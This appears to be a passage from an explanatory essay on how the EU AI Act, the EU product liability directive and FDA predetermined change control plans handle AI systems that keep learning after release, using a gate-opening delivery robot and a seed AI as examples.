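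The act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider "pre-determined" it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The exception covers less as the domain becomes more open. If the delivery robot counted as high-risk, its maker could pre-determine that it would adjust its routes, but could hardly pre-determine that it would learn to open gates if nobody had thought of gates.

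A provider might respond by describing the planned changes very broadly. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that this choice is strategic, because the scope of the first assessment determines who has to reassess the system later. In Schnurr's hospital example, one vendor's system scores the risk of surgery, and another vendor's system uses the score to set its alarm threshold after the operation. If the first vendor recalibrates its system under a plan declared in advance, this is probably not a substantial modification, yet the second system may perform worse although nobody has changed it.

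These rules do not apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment dated 8 July, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In June 2026, Schnurr reported that the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

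The act also excludes research, testing and development before release, except testing in real-world conditions, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The high-risk rules therefore do not cover most of what an AI company does to its models between releases, when it makes the deepest changes.

Under the EU's 2024 product liability directive, a manufacturer can be liable even if nobody foresaw the change. The directive covers software, and a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software or a substantial modification within their control. The robot's maker therefore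 probably could not escape liability by showing that the robot learned to open gates only after sale. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover earlier ones.

The US Food and Drug Administration can approve some changes to medical devices in advance. Congress gave it this power in December 2022. The agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and a revised version in August 2025. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan", which lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. The plan can include changes the software makes automatically.

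The maker of a heart monitor could state in such a plan how far the alarm threshold may move and which tests each new threshold must pass. The makers of a seed AI could describe the tests, but they could not list the changes.
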